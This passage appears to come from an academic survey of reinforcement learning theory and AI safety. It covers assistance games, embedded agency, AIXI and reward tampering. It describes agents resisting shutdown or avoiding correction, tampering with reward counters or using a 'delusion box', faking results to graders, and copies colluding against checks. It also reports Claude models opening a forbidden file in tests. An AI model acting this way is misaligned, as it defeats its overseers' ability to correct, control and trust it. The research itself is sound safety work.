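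The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but the risky action is better under both values, so nothing the person does can change its choice. It carries on even if the person tells it to shut down, which would be worth 0. The −50 comes up in 5% of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since nobody can win more than 2, the average payoff is negative whatever the person does.

Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. The person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but it fails if the faulty robot can find a way to take the risky action that avoids the switch. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help. A large reward makes working robots shut down too, and a reward that only compensates the robot for stopping fails if avoiding the switch brings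 even a tiny gain. Carey favours a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program is wrong, in a robot with no incentive to remove it, which making the robot uncertain doesn't ensure on its own.

The robot can also go wrong by misunderstanding how people communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of only 0.2.

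The person puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes people act as if they were alone, it expects someone building A always to start this way, and someone building B to do so half the time. The probability of A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. The person has no way to get A, because if they had started with the top, the robot would have added a block at the side and still completed B.

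A robot that expects the person to communicate does better. It reasons that someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever the person can signal each goal unambiguously without giving anything up. They leave open what to do when the same action suits several goals.

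### Fully updated deference

Even with an accurate model, the robot defers only while the person is its best source of evidence. In the off-switch game, the person is the only source. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 5 when the robot is 60% confident that the action is good. If the robot could disable the switch, read the person's old messages and then judge the action with a 5% error rate, its expected payoff would be 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their conclusion.

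AI safety researchers call the general problem *fully updated deference*. Once a machine has learned everything it can about what people want, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and has no further reason to let them correct it. A defender of assistance games can reply that such a machine would make better decisions than the people it overrules, as the car does with the toddler. That reply is good if the machine's confidence is justified, but people want an off switch mainly for the cases where it isn't, and a wrongly confident machine values the switch as little as a rightly confident one.

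### Can a machine read preferences off behaviour?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a more basic difficulty. It models a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. A machine observes only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

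Someone who loses a chess game by leaving their queen undefended may have wanted to win and made a mistake, wanted to lose and played well, or had no preference and moved out of habit. The machine can't determine which is true by watching more games, because the theorem holds even if it can already predict every move the person would make.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, which turns wants into behaviour, we get a person who wants the opposite of everything but behaves exactly the same way, and this description is about as simple as the original. The explanation that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way is among the simplest. A realistic account of human biases is probably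 more complicated, although their argument for this is informal.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs *normative assumptions* about what people plausibly want and what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot learn from observation alone. People seem to share enough of these assumptions to understand one another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A player's blunder with ten seconds left on the clock then looks like a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this idea and thought it extremely hard to apply.

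In an assistance game, the designer no longer has to write the objective, but still has to specify the assumptions the machine uses to infer it from human behaviour. A mistake in those assumptions can affect everything the machine infers. Specifying them may still be easier than writing an objective, since one good account of human error would be useful for many tasks.

### Several people, and values that are not preferences

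The basic assistance game has one person in it. Suppose two flatmates share a heating system, and one wants 19 degrees and the other 23. Even perfect information about both preferences would not settle what the system should do, because there is no single θ for it to discover. It could average the two requests and choose 21, but then the flatmate who wants 23 can get it by asking for 27. Russell lists further difficulties, including how to compare the strength of different people's preferences and what to do about people who want to harm others.

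Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right target even for one person. In their view, people construct preferences from values such as honesty, health or beauty, and sometimes those values do not produce a ranking. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may find neither better. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related objection that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one.

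In the assistance game, every value of θ gives a reward function, and a reward function compares every pair of outcomes. Evidence can rule out some values of θ, but it can never lead the robot to conclude that the person has no ranking for a given pair.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards for its social role, and align the system with those standards. A tutoring program, for example, would follow standards for good tutors, even if the pupil would prefer it to do the homework. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward is adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Their objection is therefore most serious for a general assistant that helps someone for years and may help change that person's preferences. But Russell's central idea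 could still apply to such standards, because a machine can also be unsure what its role requires and ask.

### What researchers have built

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny settings, often with ten or fewer possible objectives. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the computation needed and allowed for imperfectly rational people. The largest demonstration so far is in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The player and the assistant each receive +1 for every correct change to a block and −1 for every incorrect one.

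A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. That search requires the rewards and the outcome of each move, and here both depend on the hidden plan. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the search uses those predictions.

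The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Models that assumed people build near-optimally finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated people were too slow. Models that combined imitation with planning, using recordings of just five people, gave the best results. The table compares the finished assistant with one that learned by imitating an expert helper.

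| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from real players, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The assistant also learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself. This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while unsure of its objective. The experiment did not include an off switch, so it provides little evidence about how such a machine would respond to one. The players also had an exact plan in front of them, which people with real goals seldom have.

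*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly while the person's objective changes. Its algorithms let the two learn separately and, over many rounds, earn at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which gives it more information than it would have in the original game.

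Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would chat with it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and would gain nothing by fooling the user. But the judge's score would still be a written objective, and the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

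## What if the agent is part of the world it acts on?

An assistance game places the objective in a person instead of the machine, but it still models the machine as separate from its environment. So does the can-collecting robot's MDP, which includes two battery levels but not the computer that runs the policy. A real robot stores its policy on a chip that can overheat and that a technician can rewrite. The counter that records its reward may also be inside the robot, a few centimetres from the chip.

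Researchers call an agent *dualistic* if they model it as outside its environment and connected to it only by fixed input and output channels. An *embedded* agent is a physical part of the world it acts on. Every real machine is embedded, so treating one as dualistic is always a simplification.

### The AIXI formula

The best-known dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence. AIXI starts out without knowing which environment it is in. After each action a it receives an observation o and a reward r, up to a final step m. At step k it chooses

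aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each operator show what it ranges over. The last sum covers only the programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Each program q is a guess about how the world works, and it prints observations and rewards when given the actions. The condition on q keeps only the guesses that match both what AIXI has seen so far and the possible future it is considering. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a guess's weight, so simpler guesses count for more. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end. In the rest of the formula, each Σ sums over what the environment might send back, and each max picks AIXI's best action at that point. The argmax at the front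 returns the first action of the best plan.

Suppose only two programs matter, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, which give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to 1. AIXI can press a left button, which gives a reward of 1 under both programs, or a right button, which gives 0 under the short program and 4 under the long one. With one step remaining, the left button is better, because the right one gives 0.8 on average. With two steps remaining, AIXI presses the right button first. If the reward is 4, AIXI presses it again, and if the reward is 0, AIXI switches to the left button. That plan gives an average total reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, while pressing left twice gives 2. The formula therefore leads AIXI to explore without a separate rule for exploration.

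### Why AIXI is dualistic

AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run AIXI. The last sum depends on what every program will eventually print, and no algorithm can compute this in general, because some programs run forever without printing anything more. So none of the worlds that AIXI considers can contain AIXI. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

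*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy either. The formula has a max at every future step, so AIXI plans as though it will still be choosing well then. Suppose an approximation to AIXI runs a factory robot, and the robot could reach under a press that would damage its processor. The agent can consider worlds in which the rewards stop after that, but not one in which it carries on with a damaged policy.

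AIXI's total prediction error never exceeds that of any computable predictor by more than a fixed amount, which depends on how much weight that predictor had at the start. The known results about its *actions*, however, assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among those AIXI considers. A world that contains the agent's own computer would break that assumption.

Demski and Garrabrant complain that embedded agents face several problems that AIXI doesn't face even approximately. This complaint applies even if AIXI is an idealisation that nobody meant to build, and they accept that theorists can learn from machines that nobody could run. The table pairs four ways in which embedded agents differ from AIXI with the research problem that Demski and Garrabrant associate with each.

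| An embedded agent… | Problem | What nobody yet knows |
|---|---|---|
| has no well-defined input and output channels | Decision theory | What "the best action" means when the choice is itself a fact about the world |
| is smaller than its environment | Embedded world-models | How to reason about a world too large to represent, which includes the agent |
| can reason about itself and improve itself | Robust delegation | How to create a more capable successor that keeps the original aims |
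| consists of the same kind of parts as its environment | Subsystem alignment | How to stop parts of the agent from pursuing aims of their own |

The rows overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, which would make it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

An agent that is part of the world could not model the world in full detail without modelling itself in the same detail, and the model would be as large as the agent. Self-reference can also make an accurate model impossible. Suppose a cartographer is mapping a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. No map can be right, however much the cartographer knows.

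Robust delegation includes the problem of the previous section, since people who build a machine more capable than themselves want it to keep serving their aims and accept correction. Subsystem alignment concerns what happens inside the machine. If the machine assigns fundraising to a subprogram whose only objective is to raise money, the subprogram may propose plans that raise money but ruin the larger project. *Risks from Learned Optimization* examines training that produces such a subprogram by accident.

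### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own program and the rules of the game. It decides by searching for a proof of any sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

An agent that searches for long enough will find such a proof, even though one seems impossible. This is because in formal logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

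1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent would find it and, since 5 is larger than 0, take the five.
2. It would then get 5, so the first half of P would be true. It would not take the ten, so the second half would be true as well, simply because its condition is false.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can follow steps 1 and 2 itself, which means it can prove this statement.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
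5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five.

More thinking doesn't help the agent, because every step of its reasoning is valid. The mistake is treating "if I take the ten" as an ordinary logical condition about a fact the agent can work out in advance.

The example is slightly rigged, since finding a proof can only push this agent towards the five. A fairer design would have the agent look for any proof of what each bill pays, starting with the shortest, and take whichever bill it shows pays more. This agent takes the ten, because a short proof shows that each bill pays its face value. But if someone makes the game's program more complicated without changing what it does, the misleading proof may become the shortest.

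Using probabilities causes a similar problem. An agent that is certain it won't take the ten gives that action a probability of 0, so the expected payoff from taking it is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent is slightly uncertain, perhaps because a cosmic ray could change its choice, it may conclude that it would take the ten only if its hardware were broken, and that broken hardware usually leads to bad results. Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action at random works better, because it learns what really happens. But an action can have different effects as an accident than as a habit. For example, a security guard who steals once at random may keep the job, but an employer who could predict that the guard would steal habitually would never have hired them.

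Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future machines to turn down ten-dollar bills, and no ordinary program has this problem. The can robot compares its actions using Bellman's equation, which lists what follows from each one. Its designer wrote that list from the outside and left the robot's choice open. One advantage of the dualistic model is that it gives "the best action" a clear meaning in this way. It is much less clear how a machine could write such a list itself when it is part of the world the list describes.

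### Agents that predict themselves

The most direct way to make AIXI embedded is to include its own actions in what it has to explain. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and looks for programs that turn them into observations and rewards. Joint AIXI looks for programs that output the whole history, including the actions, so each action it takes is also evidence about which program is running.

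Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter show that it can fail in about the simplest possible environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. For some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor assigns the correct rewards a probability that shrinks towards zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's predictor always keeps some fixed weight on the rule that the reward copies the action.

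The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and no computer could generate the resulting sequence. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so we still don't know whether it would behave badly in practice. A partial fix is to rescale the predictor's probabilities, which can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Once they add up to 1, the predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. Whether it also learns environments that involve chance is an open question.

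Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an older proposal, *reflective AIXI*. It gives the agent and the programs the agent considers access to the same *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the oracle. The agent is then one of the things it can reason about. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so the proposal is hard to apply to a machine that tries to improve itself by becoming faster.

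*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops self-prediction for several agents. Each agent holds beliefs about whole universes that include both itself and its surroundings, and it predicts its own actions and observations. This changes how it treats agents that resemble it. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

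The usual analysis treats the other copy's choice as fixed. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the other copy does, so both defect and get 1. A self-predicting agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. If it thinks the two choices will match with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71, and two exact copies each get 3 by cooperating.

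The paper proves that such agents settle into an approximate equilibrium, in which each one responds as well as it can to its own beliefs. The proof assumes that every agent gave the true universe some probability from the start, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet because it is circular. If one agent adds the other's policy to its list of possibilities, its own policy changes, and the other agent's list may be out of date. The paper solves this problem by proving that a predictor can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

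These agents are idealised, and the equilibrium depends on beliefs that may be partly wrong. Experience corrects an agent's beliefs about what happens, but it may not correct beliefs about actions that nobody takes, which is also how the agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong. Still, the paper's example of agents with a common origin is several AI systems running on one base model, which is already common. If copies can coordinate without exchanging messages, this helps when they share a task but is a problem when one is supposed to check the other's work.

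### The reward as a part of the world

The position of the reward seems a more immediate problem for current machines than self-prediction. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, place the reward computation outside the agent because it defines the task, and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is true by definition in a problem set up on paper, but designers of a physical machine can only hope their engineering makes it true, because everything outside the agent, including the reward computation, is part of what the agent acts on.

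Even an agent that acts only through fixed inputs, like a player with a game controller, may not be fully separate from its environment. Some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run any code by making certain moves in a certain order. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

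Reward tampering differs from other kinds of reward hacking. The can robot is exploiting a badly written reward if it tips out its cans and collects them again, but it is tampering if it presses the button on the counter. An ordinary MDP cannot represent this difference, because the counter is part of the state like anything else, and a state in which the counter runs fast is a good state. Everitt and colleagues point out that "tampering" has no meaning until we mark part of the environment as the reward function and state how we intend it to change.

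### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what AIXI-like agents would do if they could alter what they observe. In their model, observations pass through a box before they reach the agent. The box changes nothing at first, but the agent writes the program that the box runs.

An agent that maximises reward will set the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box is real and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p on average. Leaving it alone is worth at most p r̄ + (1 − p), which allows for a perfect reward if the box turns out not to exist. Using it is therefore better at the latest when

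p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that is struggling with its real task needs less evidence that the box exists before using it. An agent that averages 0.5 will use the box once it is two thirds sure, and one that averages 0.9 will wait until it is about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. A goal-seeking agent could use it to fake the observation that its goal has been achieved, and a prediction-seeking agent could use it to make its observations predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box, because it can't learn about the world from observations it programmed itself.

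Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. A reward-maximising agent with a box gets 1 at every step for as long as its code stays intact, so its only remaining goal is to survive. They show this for a special case where the alternative to the agent's own code is a trivial program that always gets 0. Russell expects machines to resist interference so that they can finish their tasks, but this agent would resist it even with no task left to finish.

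*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. It proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. A cleaning robot that covered its own camera would then gain nothing, because it would still believe the floor was dirty. Everitt and colleagues think the idea is creative, but observe that its proponent showed it working only in specific cases.

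### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues looked for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper, however capable it is. They draw diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For an ordinary reward maximiser, one such path runs through the future reward function, because changing the function now changes the rewards the agent receives later.

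They propose that the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. Rewriting the function then does not directly raise a plan's score, because the agent does not use the new function to score the plan.

A small grid illustrates this. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a tile where the user stands, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two other tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

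| Type of agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Switches both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by the current function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Judges by the current function and ignores later changes | Leaves the tiles alone and lets the user correct it | Diamonds |
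| Treats the user as evidence about the true reward | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The second agent doesn't want to cheat, but it foresees that a corrected version of itself would carry the rocks back out, so it avoids the user to protect its present aim. The third agent plans as if it would always have its present aim, so it has no reason to avoid the user, and once corrected it works just as hard for diamonds. Its good behaviour depends on a mistake about its own future that its designer built in deliberately. The drawback is that it also won't protect its reward function from accidents or prepare for a change it could have foreseen.

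The guarantee for the third agent requires that the reward function depend only on the state of the world and affect the world only through the agent's choices. The second condition fails if others can read the function, because the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The remedy also does not solve the delusion box problem. A reward function that recognises diamonds through a camera will reward a photograph of a diamond, so the agent needs further protection, such as scoring its model of the world.

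The fourth agent comes from the assistance game. Under similar conditions, its only reason to influence what the user tells it is to make that information more useful. Such influence is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent seeking information might interrogate the user by force.

### The number on the box

An agent that scores its model of the world still has to learn which states of the world are good. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that it can't learn this from rewards alone. Cohen explains the problem with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to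 the agent as its reward.

The agent's rewards could depend on either the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. Every reward it has received fits both explanations. It can test which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Because the reward comes from the camera, the agent gets a reward of 1.

Whether the test is worth making depends mainly on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and making the card takes ten steps in which the agent neglects its work and loses 0.1 of reward per step, or 1 in total. If the camera explanation is right, the card adds 0.4 at every later step, and if it is wrong, the reward goes back to 0.6. An agent that considers the two explanations equally likely expects to gain 0.2 per later step, so it expects a net gain from the card if it plans more than 15 steps ahead. If it gives the camera explanation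 a probability of only 1%, it has to plan more than 260 steps ahead to expect a net gain.

The argument rests on six assumptions. The first four give the agent a reason to tamper. It must think of hypotheses at least as well as a person does, sensibly weigh what it would gain and lose by learning, keep an open mind about the camera explanation, and be able to test that explanation without giving up much. The other two make tampering dangerous, because people would want to take the card away. The fifth is that an agent with many possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The sixth is that an advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

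The open-mindedness assumption is doubtful for narrow systems. For a program that has seen only chess positions, "rewards come from winning" is a much simpler explanation than one about memory cells in a computer in a building. The assumption is more plausible for a system that works in the physical world and knows that it has a camera. Some critics reject the starting point, arguing that training on reward need not produce a system that seeks reward. The last two assumptions have little bearing on a machine of ordinary abilities, because its operators could take down the card.

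Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions, and have concerns about all of them. One is myopia, or planning only a short way ahead, as in the calculation above. The agent could also imitate people instead of maximising reward, or avoid risk, which could deter it from an experiment with uncertain results. Besides changing the agent in these ways, an engineer can try to put the reward where the agent can't reach it.

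### Securing the reward in practice

*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) does this for AI agents that run commands on a computer. Training often bases the reward on tests run at the end of a task or on the agent's own report, and an agent can fake either. In Ghosh's system, the agent can act only through channels that record what it does. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, signs each record so that any later change is detectable. After the task, another program with no network connection calculates the reward from the signed records and the final state of the task's services, without using the agent's report.

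Before releasing a task, Ghosh also checks that the grader gives honest solutions a score of 1 and a set of scripted cheats a score of 0. The first three tasks came with 40 such cheats.

In one task, three Claude models had to replace a leaked credential without opening other services' secrets. The records showed that they opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts, which a grader that checks only the final result would usually miss. When Ghosh restated the rule at the relevant step and spelled out what it covered, the number fell to 0 of 24. So the models probably broke the rule more because the instruction was unclear than because of any interest in the reward.

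The system uses software to enforce the boundary that Sutton and Barto drew by definition, so people can test it. The boundary is only as secure as that software, and models have sometimes acted outside the test settings built for them. The scripted cheats also cover only tricks that someone has thought of. Ghosh closed a hole in one task's grader after trial runs exposed it. The rule for holes found later is to add them to the list of cheats and issue a new version of the task.

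## What does the model leave out about learning and change?

The can-collecting robot's designer solves Bellman's equations once, and the robot then follows the same two rules for as long as it runs. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that the whole field similarly focuses on environments more than agents, an imbalance they call the *environment spotlight*. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. Q-learning, a popular algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action will lead to, is only one design for an agent.

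The second dogma that Abel and colleagues identify is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. The MDP encourages this view because a program that has found the optimal policy has nothing left to learn. The view suits backgammon and Go, whose rules stay the same, better than an office where people keep moving the furniture. Abel and colleagues would drop the first two dogmas entirely but are milder about the third, the reward hypothesis. They leave open how to measure an agent's progress when there is no final solution to compare it with.

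### Learning that never stops

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* makes the alternative precise. Abel and colleagues start with a *basis*, a set of simple agents. A *learning rule* uses the history so far to pick which member of the basis will choose the next action. An agent is a continual learner if this search never stops, meaning that no possible history leads the agent to behave like a single member forever after. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning when all the best agents for it are continual learners.

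Suppose all the cans in an office are in either the east wing or the west wing, and each night there is a 10% chance that they move to the other. The basis contains two agents, "always go east" and "always go west", and each finds the cans half the time in the long run. A robot that goes wherever the cans were the day before finds them 90% of the time. It never settles on one wing, so this is a continual reinforcement learning problem.

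Abel and colleagues tested the idea on an environment that switches at random among ten MDPs, with a probability of 0.001 at each step, and gives the agent no signal when it switches. They compared a version of Q-learning that adjusts its estimates at a constant rate with one whose adjustments shrink to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning received more reward on average, a result they call unsurprising.

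If we add "go wherever the cans were yesterday" to the basis, the same robot follows one member of the basis from the start and no longer counts as a continual learner under this definition. Abel and colleagues accept this but reply that practice narrows the choice of basis. For a neural network, the natural basis is every possible setting of its weights, and the learning rule is the training algorithm. This works well enough for engineering, but whether a system is "still learning" still depends partly on how we describe it.

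### An agent simulated inside its world

An agent may also need to keep learning because it is too small to store the best policy for everything it will meet. Researchers usually impose this limit by hand, by restricting the agent's memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates the agent inside its environment, which limits the agent automatically. The environment can run any computer program, and each part of it changes according to its immediate surroundings. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a program running in a finite patch of this environment. It has inputs, outputs and an internal state, with one rule for choosing outputs and one for updating the state.

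Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the usual agent-environment model applies to this program if the rest of the world can affect its internal state only through its inputs. The program is then a policy with memory, and everything else is a partially observable MDP. The result is useful because it shows when an embedded agent can be treated as a dualistic one. But a technician who opens a robot's case and edits its memory breaks the condition, since the edit doesn't arrive as an input. The result therefore doesn't cover this kind of outside correction, which matters a great deal for safety.

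They also propose an objective called *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that would produce the agent's future inputs and outputs. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that would do so if it could also use the agent's past. The agent's score is the first length minus the second. An agent that always does the same thing scores about 0, because a short program can produce its future even without the past. An agent that acts at random also scores about 0, because its past doesn't help shorten the program. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible score depends on the agent's capacity. A high score doesn't guarantee learning, though, since a program that keeps repeating the same thousand random digits also scores well.

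No algorithm can compute K in general, so the objective uses prediction errors instead. The agent predicts its own future behaviour, and its score is the amount by which its errors would grow if the predictor stopped learning now. If the frozen predictor's errors would total 5 and the learning predictor's total 2, the score is 3. An agent that stops learning provably scores lower on this objective than it could have. This is close to true by construction, because once the predictor stops learning, the two totals are equal and the score is zero. The result doesn't show that a robot with an ordinary task has to keep learning.

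In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, so any novelty had to come from changes in its policy. Deep networks with ReLU units, a common non-linear design, failed to sustain a high score, and their actions had no predictable structure. The actions of deep linear networks settled into a slowly changing wave, and adding layers raised these networks' scores considerably. This is some evidence that a common kind of network struggles to keep adapting indefinitely, but the test is very different from any practical task.

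### The fixed-policy assumption

People who picture an AI system as unchanging can overlook things that matter for safety. Flint (2021), in *Pitfalls of the agent model*, points out that under the agent-environment model, we usually see the environment as changing over time and the agent's decision rule as fixed. Much of the theory depends on this assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. If the reward function could change freely from one step to the next, the behaviour would reveal almost nothing about it.

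People who picture a system this way tend to expect a single moment when they hand over control. They then seem to face a choice between solving every philosophical and technical problem beforehand and releasing a powerful system that might act badly. Flint thinks they have another option, because designers could build a system that people keep changing, and companies already replace their models every few months. But even without this picture, there may be a last moment for correcting a system, whatever its designers intended, if Russell is right that capable machines will resist changes to their objectives.

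The assumption also draws attention to the decision rule and away from the sensors, motors and computer, which may need just as much care. A machine can make a similar mistake about itself. If a slow motor makes its arm arrive late, and its model of itself doesn't allow for slow motors, it may attribute the delay to something in the environment.

Flint also worries about a machine that infers what people value but assumes that their values never change. Such a machine will misread children, and adults whose lives have changed. For example, if its records show that someone ate meat for twenty years and has been vegetarian for one, it might infer that the person still likes meat and treat the vegetarian meals as mistakes.

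A machine that models itself as a fixed rule may not understand attempts to correct it. A person trying to modify it would seem to be behaving bizarrely. In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent that planned for later changes avoided the user, while the agent that ignored those changes let the user correct it. A machine that doesn't understand correction may therefore be safer than one that does, provided it has no other reason to push the person out of the way.

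### A fixed function of a changing history

A defender of the model can reasonably argue that it includes learning, because the history-based definition makes an agent a function of everything that has happened so far. A program that changes its weights after every step still fits this definition, since its history determines the weights, which determine what it does. The robot that follows the cans uses the same rule every day, even though it goes to different wings. AIXI learns throughout its lifetime and is still a single policy in this sense.

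This reply preserves the definition, but it covers only changes that come from the agent's history. If a developer loads new weights overnight, the robot's next action depends on something it never observed. We could count the update as an observation, or treat the developer as part of the agent. Either choice moves the boundary between agent and environment, and the second gives us a function that describes a company as much as a program. Flint considers a related fix, in which some actions and observations can modify the policy, but objects that if every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer apply.

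The reply is also of little use to a safety tester. With just two actions and two observations, there are more than a million possible histories of ten steps, and a learning system could act differently after each one. A test result for a system with frozen weights and no memory still holds next year for the same input, but if the system keeps learning, the result may not hold next week. Although some fixed function determines what the system will do, nobody can inspect the function's value for a history that hasn't happened yet.

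### Does a trained system pursue reward?

Part of this problem doesn't arise for most current AI systems, because their weights stay fixed after release. As *Two notions of a goal* points out, such a system acquires its goals during training and only acts on them afterwards, whereas people do both at once. The agent-environment model has only one objective, so it is easy to assume that the trained system pursues the objective it was trained on.

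Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent with reward generally won't make it seek reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens a routine like "if there is rubbish in view, grab it", but nothing to do with the button. If the robot later works out that pressing the button produces reward, that fact gives it no reason to press the button. It might even have a reason not to, because doing so would train it to pursue button presses and leave the rubbish on the floor.

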